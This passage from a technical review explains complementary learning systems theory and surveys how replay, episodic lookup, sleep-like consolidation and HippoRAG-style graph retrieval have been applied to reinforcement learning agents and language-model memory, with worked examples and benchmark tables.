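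McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, examined the problem in a network with more structured knowledge. They trained it on facts about plants and animals, for example that a robin can grow, move and fly. Over 500 passes through these facts, the network came to give similar internal codes to similar things. It separated plants from animals first, and only later trees from flowers and birds from fish. These codes let it generalise. After learning only that a sparrow is a bird, it answered questions about what a sparrow has or can do with the properties that robins and canaries share.

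The researchers then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they repeated the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly, but it began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with all the old ones, the network learned much more slowly, but with very little damage to what it already knew. Overlapping codes produced both the useful inference about sparrows and the false one about robins, so giving every animal a separate code would remove both.

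The changes also have to be small. Many learning rules move an estimate $w$ part of the way towards the latest observation $x$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \epsilon\,(x - w)$$

Suppose a network's estimate $w$ of the share of birds that fly has reached 1 after many robins. A single penguin ($x = 0$) lowers $w$ to 0 if the learning rate $\epsilon$ is 1, but only to 0.95 if $\epsilon$ is 0.05. A small $\epsilon$ in effect averages over many cases, which gives a better estimate for birds in general, but the network learns very little from any one event.

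### Fast storage, slow learning and replay

Some events are too important to learn gradually. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of someone who narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place from then on. In the theory, the hippocampus stores each such event at once in its own separate pattern, then replays it to the cortex during rest and sleep. The cortex therefore receives each new event mixed with others and can learn it gradually, as the network did in the successful penguin training. A hippocampus alone would not be enough, because its capacity is limited and its separate patterns don't capture what events have in common.

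If the theory is right, memories should gradually come to depend less on the hippocampus. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampal system was extensively damaged within a day of learning performed no better than chance, while rats damaged later did much better. If memories only faded with time, a longer wait before the damage could not have helped.

Recordings from rodents show replay more directly. As an animal explores, its place cells fire one after another. When it later rests or sleeps, they fire in sequence again in bursts, about 20 times faster, and activity in the cortex fluctuates in step with these bursts. Rats consolidate memories less well when experimenters disrupt the bursts.

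Kumaran and colleagues also changed the original theory, which had held that the cortex always learns slowly. Rats needed several weeks to learn six pairings between a flavour and the place in an arena where they would find food. After that, they learned two new pairings in one trial each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats did not learn new pairings this fast in an unfamiliar arena. A simulated network behaved similarly, learning quickly about a new bird that flies and slowly about a new bird that swims instead. The speed of learning in the cortex seems to depend on how well new information fits what the cortex has already learned.

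Their other change concerns which events the hippocampus replays. Replay favours rewarding events, and the hippocampus may give extra weight to anything rare but significant. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one dangerous one needs the dangerous encounter to count for more than its share. The same bias can do harm, and may help explain how a single terrible memory comes to dominate in post-traumatic stress disorder.

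### When consolidation should stop

The facts about robins and penguins were always true, but most experience mixes regular patterns with accidents. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, simulated learning from such experience with three networks. A "teacher", representing the world, produced examples. A "notebook", a Hopfield network representing the hippocampus, stored 100 of them after one exposure. A "student", representing the cortex, trained on examples that the notebook replayed.

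With enough replay, the student could reproduce the stored examples. Whether it also became better at predicting new ones depended on how much random noise the teacher added:

| Signal-to-noise ratio of the teacher | Student's predictions of new examples as replay continued |
|---|---|
| No noise | Kept improving |
| 4 | Improved, then got worse |
| 0.05 | Got worse from the start |

When the examples were noisy, the student eventually learned the noise as well as the pattern, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a memory when more consolidation would harm generalisation, and that the rest of the memory stays in the hippocampus permanently. In one version of their simulation, the system set aside a tenth of the stored examples and stopped training when the student's errors on them began to rise. Engineers commonly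 use this method, though Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain does exactly the same.

Overfitting was worst when the student had as many stored examples as weights. This was also where replay helped most, compared with a student that saw each example only once. An agent with a moderate amount of experience can therefore benefit most from replay, but too much replay can also harm it most.

Sun's group illustrates the idea with a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her cortex should learn that birds catch fish and that fresh strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt matched the strawberries. Her hippocampus may still help her remember the shirt. The cortex should learn a reliable relationship even if there is no reason for it. Paris could have had another name, but it is always the capital of France, so the cortex should learn that fully.

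This could explain, after the fact, why hippocampal damage spares old memories in some studies but not in others, since the material may have differed in predictability. A direct test would have to vary predictability deliberately, and nobody can yet measure how predictable a real experience is.

### Replaying experience to train an agent

Reinforcement learning has borrowed both replay and fast lookup. The best-known use of replay is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each step it stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a buffer, which often holds millions of such records. It trains on records drawn from the buffer at random, moving its estimate towards

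$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and $\tilde{Q}$ is an older copy of the network. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would be like teaching the network about penguins alone. Random selection avoids this by mixing old and new steps. A later version, Prioritised Replay, selects the more significant steps more often, as the hippocampus may do.

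Replay kept DQN's training stable, but learning was still slow. DQN needed more than 200 hours of play to reach scores that people reach in two hours (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017, *Neural Episodic Control*). Its learning rate had to be small, and information about a reward spread back through earlier moves only one step at a time.

### Looking up what worked before

The agent in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) does without the slow network. It keeps a table of the highest total reward it has obtained after taking each action in each state. When a game ends, it works backwards through its moves and updates the table. In a state it has never seen, it averages the values from the 11 most similar states. It nearly always chooses the action with the highest value.

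On five Atari games, this agent learned faster at first than DQN and two other systems, although some of these later overtook it on Q*bert and River Raid. It benefited from repetition in these games, where 10% to 60% of the situations it met were exact copies of earlier ones. But it also learned quickly to collect apples in a three-dimensional environment where fewer than 0.1% of situations were exact copies, though a conventional system later overtook it.

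The table has a serious flaw in games of chance because its values can never fall. Suppose one lever gives 10 points once in every hundred pulls and another always gives 1. After one 10-point pull, the agent would always prefer the worse lever.

Pritzel and colleagues put a trained network in front of the table. It turns the screen into a short description $h$, and a separate memory for each action holds earlier descriptions $h_i$ with their estimated values $v_i$. The estimate for an action is a weighted average:

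$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + 0.001}$$

The agent uses the 50 most similar entries for each action. Suppose there were only three:

| Action | Squared distance | Similarity $k$ | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.099 | 10 | 8 |
| Left | 0.199 | 5 | 4 |
| Left | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0.049 | 20 | 5 |
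| Right | 0.249 | 4 | 10 |
| Right | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

The estimate for left is (80 + 20 + 0)/16 = 6.25, and for right it is (100 + 40 + 0)/25 = 5.6, so the agent goes left. If going left turns out to be worth 12, the agent stores that value with the current description. The next time it is in exactly the same state, the new entry has a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1,000, and the estimate for left rises to 11.9. DQN would need many small updates to change its estimate that much.

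The network learns from rewards which details on the screen matter. Blundell's agent compressed the image with either a random formula or a variational autoencoder, the type of network used in the HP Labs prototype. Neither method uses rewards, so an autoencoder may keep irrelevant details such as the score display.

Pritzel and colleagues tested the systems on 57 Atari games. The figures below are median scores across the games, where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human player's score.

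| Frames played | DQN | Prioritised Replay | Blundell's agent | Neural Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

By 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, Prioritised Replay had overtaken Neural Episodic Control, with a mean score of 332% against 145%. Looking up past episodes gave a quick start, but training a network on them gave better results in the end, as complementary learning systems theory would predict.

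Later agents have far exceeded these scores, but the lookup method has lasted longer. Ritter and colleagues' agent used a similar store for its saved LSTM states. *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* combined the method with a technique for reusing skills on new tasks. The survey *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes episodic reinforcement learning among the methods it links to the brain's cognitive functions.

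### When to store and when to retrieve

Neural Episodic Control stores every step and consults its memory before every move. In *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, Lu, Hasson and colleagues (2022) investigated whether it is better to be more selective. In their model, an LSTM represents the cortex, and a store of snapshots of the LSTM's state represents the hippocampus. A gate controls how strongly the snapshots influence the LSTM.

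The model had to predict what would happen next in an event of 16 steps, with four possible outcomes at each. Hidden features of the situation determined the outcomes. On a visit to a coffee shop, for instance, sunny weather might mean the barista will be happy. The model saw one feature at a time in random order. It gained points for a correct prediction, lost points for a wrong one, and got nothing for answering "don't know". Through reinforcement learning, it learned when to open the gate.

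Lu and colleagues based the simulation on an experiment in which people watched an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in two parts. Some saw the parts back to back, some saw them a day apart, and some saw only the second part. During the first two minutes of the second part, activity in the hippocampus and cortex was most closely coupled in the people who had waited a day. People who had watched the parts back to back had the same episodic memories available but needed them less.

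The model behaved similarly. When its working memory still held the first part of an event, it kept the gate mostly closed. When the researchers cleared its working memory between the parts, it opened the gate and recovered the right snapshot. Retrieving the wrong snapshot can overwrite correct information, so retrieval is worthwhile mainly when the model is uncertain. A higher penalty for errors made the model retrieve later, after it had seen more clues. After its working memory was cleared, it answered "don't know" 15.8% of the time with the highest penalty, compared with 0.3% with no penalty. It was also slower to retrieve if its training had included many similar events.

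The researchers set by hand when the model stored snapshots. It predicted better when it saved one snapshot at the end of each event than when it also saved one halfway through. A halfway snapshot contains fewer features of the event and is easier to confuse with snapshots of other events. Yet the model tended to retrieve it instead of the complete one, because the model's state early in the second part was more like its state halfway through the first than its state at the end of the first. Brain scans show that the human hippocampus is especially active at the ends of events, and this is a plausible reason why.

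The researchers also told the model where each event ended, which an agent outside the laboratory would have to work out. A language-model agent that saved nothing until the end of a task would lose its memory of that task if it crashed. It could instead write notes as it goes, mark them as unfinished, and replace them with a single record when the task is over. To apply the finding about retrieval, it could search its memory only when the context window lacks the answer, since an irrelevant passage can mislead it.

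### What language-model agents call sleep

Spens and Burgess simulated consolidation by training the language model itself on replayed stories. Most current agents that "sleep" rewrite their stored text instead of changing the model's weights. Letta, a company that makes software for agents, calls this sleep-time compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a similar feature from Anthropic, "Dreams", which developers can run in the background with a fixed token budget. The guide stresses that such a process should propose its changes and leave a record that people can inspect, so it can't silently alter the agent's memory.

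In terms of complementary learning systems theory, this is closer to reorganizing memories in the hippocampus than to training the cortex. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) goes further, proposing to replace the separate stages of training and use with a repeating cycle that includes a sleep phase, in which the model itself consolidates what it has learned. *Learning to Forget* (2026) applies a learned sleep cycle to the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for the text in its context window, to stop outdated information from interfering with newer information. The system did much better than its competitors on a controlled test of this interference, but it still failed when there was a great deal of outdated information.

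*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, built at Microsoft, in which each mechanism has a counterpart in the brain.

| Mechanism | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Processes new events in batches, every six hours by default, removing near-duplicates and promoting the most important | Main source of the improvement |
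| Forgetting | Halves the importance of a waiting event every 29 days or so, and drops low-value events that closely resemble others | Tested together with consolidation |
| Maturation | Keeps a new summary out of search results for its first week | Not tested |
| Reconsolidation | Allows changes to a memory for an hour after retrieval | No measurable gain |
| Knowledge graph, searched together with the text | Links the people and things that memories mention | No measurable gain |

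Maturation copies a finding that memory traces in the cortex form immediately but stay silent for days. The strength of a summary after $t$ hours is

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-168)/48}}$$

This gives 0.03 at the start, 0.5 after a week, when the summary becomes searchable, and 0.97 after two weeks. But in all the experiments, the researchers fixed the strength at 1.

The first test used 120,000 events from the public issue tracker of VSCode, a code editor, and measured how well the system kept the events that later activity would refer to. The system scored 97.2%, against 75.4% for keeping everything, with a store 58% smaller. This is a good result for a log full of repetition, but it doesn't show that an agent would work better with the smaller store. If the score is precision in the usual sense, it also doesn't count useful events that the system threw away.

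The second test used 500 questions about long personal conversations, which contain little repetition. With duplicates removed, the system answered 76.8% correctly, about the same as an ordinary search of the full text (78.4%). When it merged similar passages into summaries, accuracy fell to 48.4%, because the summaries lost the details needed to answer the questions.

Complementary learning systems theory does not support this kind of merging, because in the theory the cortex extracts what many episodes have in common while the hippocampus keeps the episodes themselves. In Sun's version, the hippocampus may keep some of them indefinitely. An agent could likewise write a summary and also keep the original passages, but the experiment did not include that option.

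The tested system was also less brain-like than its description. The design scores each event's importance using five factors with biological counterparts, such as recency and surprise. When Kerestecioglu and colleagues calibrated the score on artificial conversations, recency was barely better than chance at telling substantial remarks from filler (0.51, where 0.5 is chance). The length of the remark was the best guide (0.77). The score they used depended mostly on length and position in the conversation.

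Other systems imitate dreaming as well as replay. *SCM* (2026) has one sleep phase that strengthens important associations and another that generates new ones. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) gives reason for caution about inventing material offline. It tested Hoel's proposal that dreams distort the day's events to prevent overfitting, much as engineers add noise when they train a network. An agent rewrote its text memory every night, in some conditions from corrupted material, and the corruption did not help. The language model identified random text as damaged and left it out, but it stored plausible wrong details as fact, even when the transcript also contained the right ones.

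Noise can help a neural network because training averages over many examples, so no single distortion has much influence. Text memories aren't averaged this way, so a false sentence stays until something removes it. An agent that generates new associations while idle should therefore label them as guesses and keep the transcripts to check them against later.

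## How does HippoRAG turn hippocampal indexing into text retrieval?

A search by embedding returns passages that resemble the question, so it works poorly when the answer depends on two passages with little in common. Suppose someone asks which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. One passage mentions that Thomas Südhof teaches at Stanford and another that he studies Alzheimer's. Neither stands out among thousands of passages about other Stanford professors and other Alzheimer's researchers, but a person who had heard of Südhof would probably think of him quickly. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) suggested in *HippoRAG* that people can do this because the hippocampus keeps an index that associates separate memories, and built a retrieval system on the same plan.

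### From passages to a graph

Each part of the system has a claimed counterpart in the brain:

| Brain region | Counterpart in HippoRAG | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Language model | Extracts facts from passages and names from questions |
| Parahippocampal regions | Encoder (a network that produces embeddings) | Links phrases with nearly the same meaning |
| Hippocampus | Graph of phrases and a search algorithm | Stores the index and completes a partial cue |

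Before anyone asks a question, the language model reads each passage, lists the names in it, and writes out its facts as triples of subject, relation and object. It extracted "Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira" from a passage about the footballer Alhandra, and "Vila Franca de Xira, is a municipality in, Lisbon District" from another passage. Each subject and object becomes a node in a graph, and each relation becomes an edge. The two triples share the node Vila Franca de Xira, so the graph connects Alhandra to Lisbon District even though the model read the two passages separately. The system also adds an edge between any two phrases whose embeddings from the encoder have a similarity above 0.8, and records how often each phrase occurs in each passage.

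Some of these counterparts are loose. The language model stands for the cortex, but the index points to content in the passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compare extracting separate phrases with pattern separation, but HippoRAG uses a single "Stanford" node for all passages that mention Stanford. Notes on two visits to the same cinema would share many nodes, and only the record of which phrase came from which passage would keep the notes apart.

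### Searching with Personalized PageRank

PageRank, the algorithm that originally powered Google's search engine, estimates how often someone who followed links at random would arrive at each page. In Personalized PageRank, the walker keeps jumping back to a few chosen starting nodes, or seeds. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) gives the update as

$$v^{(k+1)} = (1-d)\,e_s + d\,v^{(k)}\,T$$

Here $v^{(k)}$ is the weight on every node after $k$ steps, $e_s$ is the starting weight on the seeds, and $T$ gives the share of a node's weight that goes to each of its neighbours. HippoRAG sets $d$, the probability of following an edge instead of jumping back to the seeds, to 0.5.

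For the Stanford question, the language model extracts "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", and the encoder finds the closest node to each. These two nodes are the seeds, and each starts with half the weight. Suppose each seed is linked to two people, and only Südhof is linked to both seeds. Each seed sends 0.25 to each of its neighbours, so Südhof receives 0.5 and the other two people receive 0.25 each. Multiplying by $d$ halves these amounts, and the jump back returns 0.25 to each seed.

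| Node | Start | After one step | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Südhof | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Another Stanford professor | 0 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Another Alzheimer's researcher | 0 | 0.125 | 0.08 |

Finally, the system scores each passage by adding up the weights of the phrases in it, so passages about Südhof move up the ranking.

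Südhof's two-to-one advantage depends on the seeds having the same number of neighbours. If the graph linked Stanford to 1,000 people and Alzheimer's to ten, Stanford would pass 0.0005 to each neighbour and Alzheimer's would pass 0.05. Südhof would receive only 1% more than the other Alzheimer's researchers, and a little weight from elsewhere in the graph could change the order. The search also ignores the meaning of relations, so an edge for "works at" counts the same as one for "gave a lecture at". *Breaking the Static Graph* proposes edge weights that depend on the question.

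HippoRAG's way of weighting rare terms did come from thinking about what a brain could compute. Search engines usually give rare words more weight, which requires a count over the whole collection. HippoRAG instead divides each seed's weight by the number of passages that contain it, because a node could store that number locally. Removing this step lowered the average score from 72.9 to 70.9, but the ablations did not compare it with the usual method.

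### The 2024 results

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG with GPT-3.5 as its language model on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA. Most of the questions need facts from more than one passage. They measured recall@5, the percentage of the needed passages that appear among the first five results.

| System | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
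|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| IRCoT with ColBERTv2 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG | 57.6 | 93.9 | 83.0 |

ColBERTv2 is a retriever that compares a question and a passage in finer detail than a single embedding allows. IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning with a language model, so it can use the results of each search to decide what to look for next.

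HippoRAG's large gain was on 2Wiki, whose questions centre on named people and things and so suit a graph of names. Running a thousand questions through HippoRAG cost about $0.10 and took three minutes, compared with $1 to $3 and 20 to 40 minutes for IRCoT. But building the index for 10,000 passages took an hour and cost $15, while ColBERTv2 needed seven minutes and no paid model.

HippoRAG ranked Südhof first for the Stanford question, while neither ColBERTv2 nor IRCoT ranked him in the top three. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues showed only four questions of this kind, using passages they collected for the purpose, so these examples illustrate the method more than they measure its performance.

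The HippoRAG paper also examines 100 errors on MuSiQue. In 48 of them, the system extracted too little from the question. Asked "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?", it extracted only "Windows 8" and lost the browser. Another 24 errors came from the graph search, and 28 came from facts that the language model missed while indexing. The missed facts included dates, such as the years of the war in which Jefferson Davis fought. Losing dates is a serious fault in an episodic memory, though a modest one in a system that answers questions about an encyclopedia.

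### What HippoRAG 2 changed

Better embedding models soon removed most of HippoRAG's advantage. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) reran the original system with a stronger language model and with NV-Embed-v2, a large embedding model, as its encoder, and compared it with ordinary vector search using NV-Embed-v2 alone. The original system kept a clear lead only on 2Wiki. The researchers blamed its focus on names, which discards context when it reads both the passages and the question.

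HippoRAG 2 restores context in three ways. It makes each passage a node, with an edge to every phrase the passage contains. It compares the whole question with whole triples instead of extracting names from the question. A language model also discards irrelevant triples before the graph search, and if none remain, the system returns the vector search results. Every passage also serves as a weak seed for the graph search, with its similarity to the question multiplied by 0.05.

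One test question asked which county contains the birthplace of the footballer Erik Hort. The system matched the question to "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello", and the graph search ranked the passage about Montebello, New York, third. NV-Embed-v2 did not rank that passage in its top three.

| Recall@5 | NV-Embed-v2 alone | HippoRAG, rerun | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 69.7 | 53.2 | 74.7 |
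| 2Wiki | 76.5 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| HotpotQA | 94.5 | 77.3 | 96.3 |
| NaturalQuestions (single facts) | 75.4 | 44.4 | 78.0 |
| PopQA (single facts) | 51.0 | 53.8 | 51.7 |

The researchers then removed the changes one at a time and averaged recall over the first three collections. The full system scored 87.1. Going back to names from the question reduced this to 74.6, and removing the passage nodes reduced it to 81.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from restoring the context that an ordinary embedding already captures. Removing the language-model filter, which the researchers call "recognition memory" after a process in human memory, made the least difference, lowering the score to 86.4.

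### Later rivals

Several systems have since matched or passed HippoRAG 2, some without a graph. *Read the Route* (2026) reran HippoRAG 2 on MuSiQue and got a recall@5 of 74.5, against 69.3 for NV-Embed-v2 alone. IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, reached 78.4 with the same encoder and a 27-billion-parameter language model. On 2Wiki, HippoRAG 2 scored 93.4 and IRCoT 92.6. Repeated searching can evidently provide much of the graph's benefit, although it needs several language model calls per question.

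Other rivals keep a graph but build it differently. *Efficient Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Token Co-occurrence Graphs* (2026) links tokens that occur together, and reports a 9.73% gain in recall@5 over HippoRAG 2 on MuSiQue. *RAGU* (2026) questions how far comparisons of final answers can be trusted, because HippoRAG 2 gives short answers by default and the usual scores favour them. When the researchers made the other systems answer briefly, HippoRAG 2 kept a genuine lead only on MuSiQue, with 54.4 against 40.1 for their own system.

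Graphs do not help with every kind of question. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found ordinary RAG better at retrieving single facts, because a graph search brings in related but redundant material. Graphs did better as the questions grew more complex. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) tested questions that need several facts, using Llama-3-70B, and found the original HippoRAG barely more accurate than ordinary RAG (57.3% against 56.8%), though its recall was higher.

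### People and retrievers under interference

These tests measure whether a system finds linked facts, but not whether it can tell apart memories that share a cue. Psychologists have studied this kind of interference since the 1970s as the "fan effect". The more facts a person has learned about something, the slower and less accurate they are at retrieving any one of them.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, compared the fan effect in 112 people and three retrievers. The people studied 60 sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" for five seconds each, did arithmetic for two minutes, and then judged whether each of 120 sentences was one they had studied or a new combination of a studied person and place. Each cue had one, two or four associations for the people, and up to eight for the retrievers. To test the retrievers, the researchers searched with the name of the person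 in the sentence and counted a trial as correct if the right sentence came first.

They fitted both sets of results with

$$d'(f) = d'_0 - \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\ln f$$

where $f$ is the number of facts that share the cue, $d'$ measures how well the system can tell the right memory from its competitors, and $d'_0$ is its value when there is only one fact. A larger slope $\alpha/\sigma$ means more interference. The researchers also measured whether each system was better with the last items in a list or the first. A ratio above 1 means a stronger advantage for the last.

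| | Interference slope | 95% interval | Last-to-first ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.35–0.47 | 1.43 |
| HippoRAG | 0.44 | 0.37–0.51 | 0.89 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.53 | 0.45–0.61 | Not measured |
| Dense retrieval (DPR) | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.52 |

DPR, which gives each passage a single embedding, fell from 94.1% accuracy with one fact per cue to 58.2% with four, while people fell from 91.2% to 71.8%. HippoRAG was close to people on this measure, and their intervals overlap. But its interval also overlaps that of ColBERTv2, which has no graph, so the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish the brain-inspired system from a good conventional one. Unlike people, HippoRAG also did no better on recent items.

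The slopes need some caution. Guo and colleagues report that people's $d'$ fell from 2.84 to 1.67 between one fact and four. By their formula, that is a slope of about 0.84, twice the fitted value. The tasks also differed, because people judged whole sentences, whereas the retrievers received only a name, which can't by itself identify one of several sentences about that person. The order of the systems is probably more reliable than the exact values, and the drop in accuracy supports the contrast between people and DPR.

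Guo and colleagues are cautious about interpreting HippoRAG's result. HippoRAG combines a sparse index modelled on the hippocampus with a PageRank graph search, which has advantages unrelated to the brain. The missing control is a graph retriever not modelled on the hippocampus, such as Microsoft's GraphRAG. If HippoRAG resisted interference better than such a system, the hippocampal idea would explain the advantage. Otherwise, the result would support using graph retrieval in general.

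### Looking for the missing control

HippoRAG's ablations show that the graph search improves retrieval. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used only the seeds, average recall@5 fell from 72.9 to 56.2, and adding the seeds' immediate neighbours raised it only to 59.2. But these ablations compare the graph search with weaker ways of using the same graph, so they can't show whether a hippocampal design adds anything.

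The 2025 paper on HippoRAG 2 comes closer to a like-for-like comparison because it ran GraphRAG and the original HippoRAG with the same language model. GraphRAG also builds a graph, but uses it to write summaries of related material. GraphRAG gave better answers on four of the seven collections, including MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The original HippoRAG did better on the other three and on average (53.1 against 49.6). HippoRAG 2 beat GraphRAG on all seven.

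*TopoGraphRAG-Bench* (2026) tested similar systems on documents whose page layout matters. GraphRAG and HippoRAG recalled about the same share of the evidence for single-fact questions (0.707 and 0.711). GraphRAG scored higher on questions that follow a chain of facts (0.617 to HippoRAG's 0.500) and on questions that combine several sources (0.484 to 0.226). HippoRAG's lead over a plain graph system therefore depends on the material. None of these comparisons increased the number of facts that share a cue, so none of them is the test that Guo and colleagues asked for.

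GraphRAG is also an imperfect control because its summaries are another difference from HippoRAG. A better control would keep HippoRAG's passages and PageRank but link two names whenever they occur in the same passage, as in the co-occurrence graphs that *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) includes alongside HippoRAG. If such a graph resisted interference equally well, HippoRAG's resistance would not depend on the language model's extraction of triples.

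Work on other graph systems suggests that what the edges represent matters a great deal. *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs* (2026) ran the same PageRank-style search on two graphs, one whose edges represented similarity between passages and one whose edges represented how much one passage adds to another. The second graph gave better results. Replacing the paper's version of PageRank with a more ordinary one lowered recall by only 0.46 points, but lowered the answer score by 2.39 points. In *PAGE-RAG* (2026), graph connections alone were a weak guide to which passages support an answer.

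PageRank isn't essential either. *Geometric Gain Graph* (2026) reports better answers on every dataset after replacing it with a different way of spreading weight through the graph. But *LinearRAG* (2025), which builds its graph differently, was less accurate without PageRank.

In *Association ≠ Similarity*, Dury (2026) used a small network instead of a graph. Dury trained it to recognise pairs of passages needed to answer the same question, then used it to reorder the results of a vector search. On HotpotQA, this raised recall@5 from 0.831 to 0.916. Training the network on pairs of similar passages instead made retrieval worse than vector search alone, so association and similarity are different signals.

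However, the successful training pairs included those for the test questions. When Dury left these out, recall was 0.832, practically the same as without the network. The network had learned particular associations that did not generalize. Learning particular associations suits a memory of events, but an agent rarely knows in advance which memories it will need together. It has to get its associations from what occurred together, as HippoRAG does from the text.

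On present evidence, HippoRAG's gains come from connecting passages through the things they mention and from searching with several cues at once. Indexing theory inspired this design, but it could also have been developed from web search techniques without any knowledge of the hippocampus.

### PageRank and the successor representation

A mathematical result offers a different link to the brain. In reinforcement learning, the successor representation is a table of how often an agent that starts in one state can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less:

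$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots = (I-\gamma T)^{-1}$$

Here $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Some neuroscientists propose that the hippocampus uses a table like this for navigation, partly because it can reproduce the firing patterns of place cells and grid cells.

Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, solved the PageRank formula for the point at which the weights stop changing. In the notation used above, this gives

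$$v = (1-d)\,e_s\,(I-dT)^{-1}$$

which contains the same matrix if $\gamma = d$. The final PageRank weights are therefore the discounted visits to expect from the seeds, multiplied by $1-d$. In the Stanford example, the 0.17 for Südhof corresponds to a third of a visit. Millidge's hypothesis is that the hippocampus performs this one calculation both for finding a way through space and for retrieving memories.

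Millidge also equates the PageRank weights with the value of each state, treating the seeds as rewards. This holds only if the walk runs in the opposite direction. With rewards on "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", all three people in the example have the same value, because a walk from any of them leads straight to a reward. PageRank gives Südhof twice as much weight as each of the other two, because weight reaches him from both seeds.

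The shared matrix doesn't show that the hippocampus runs PageRank. Millidge acknowledges that researchers dispute whether the hippocampus contains a successor representation, and that recall may be a simpler, single-step process like a Hopfield network's. Nobody has explained how the circuits of the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1 could compute PageRank. The connection to the successor representation also isn't unique to HippoRAG, since any system that uses Personalized PageRank, including LinearRAG, shares it.

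## Do brain-inspired memories help language-model agents over long histories?

Unlike the fixed collection of passages that HippoRAG searches, an agent's history grows with every conversation, consists largely of small talk, and contains facts that later stop being true. Several systems from 2026 borrow ideas about human memory to handle such histories, and they usually beat ordinary embedding search in their designers' experiments. However, much of the gain comes from keeping dated records and letting a language model search more than once, neither of which requires a theory of the brain.

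### What the tests ask

LoCoMo, the most common test, contains conversations between two people, written by language models with human help. They average about 300 turns and run to as many as 35 sessions. The usual version has ten conversations and 1,986 questions, such as "Which books has John recommended to James?" The conversations contain no answer to 446 of the questions, and a good system should notice this.

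LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens of chat between a user and an assistant. One question requires a system to find a total cost in one conversation and a quantity in another. Others are about facts that have changed.

Tan, Subagdja and Tan (2026), in *ARTEM*, tested episodic memory more directly, with four tasks. If the history included several visits to the cinema, for example, an agent might have to find one visit from a partial cue, report that it has no record of a visit that never took place, identify the latest visit, or list the visits in order.

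On LoCoMo and LongMemEval, another language model usually marks each answer against a reference answer. The reference answers have faults, such as a list of John's books that includes both *The Name of the Wind* and the *Kingkiller Chronicle*, the series that contains it. The histories in both tests would also fit in the context window of a leading model, so neither test requires external memory.

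### Separate stores for separate kinds of memory

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BMAM*, divide an agent's memory among five components and name each after a brain region.

| Component | What it keeps or does |
|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Dated episodes, with a timeline for each person or thing |
| Temporal lobe | General facts, drawn from episodes that are important and often used |
| Amygdala | Marks of importance, for example on the news that a user has defended a PhD thesis |
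| Prefrontal cortex | The ten most recent items, and the choice of which stores to search |
| Basal ganglia | Habits, such as a user's preferred programming language |

To answer a question, BMAM searches by words, by embedding, through a graph of facts and along the timelines. It then merges the ranked lists with a standard formula from search engines:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{s} \frac{w_s}{60 + \text{rank}_s(d)}$$

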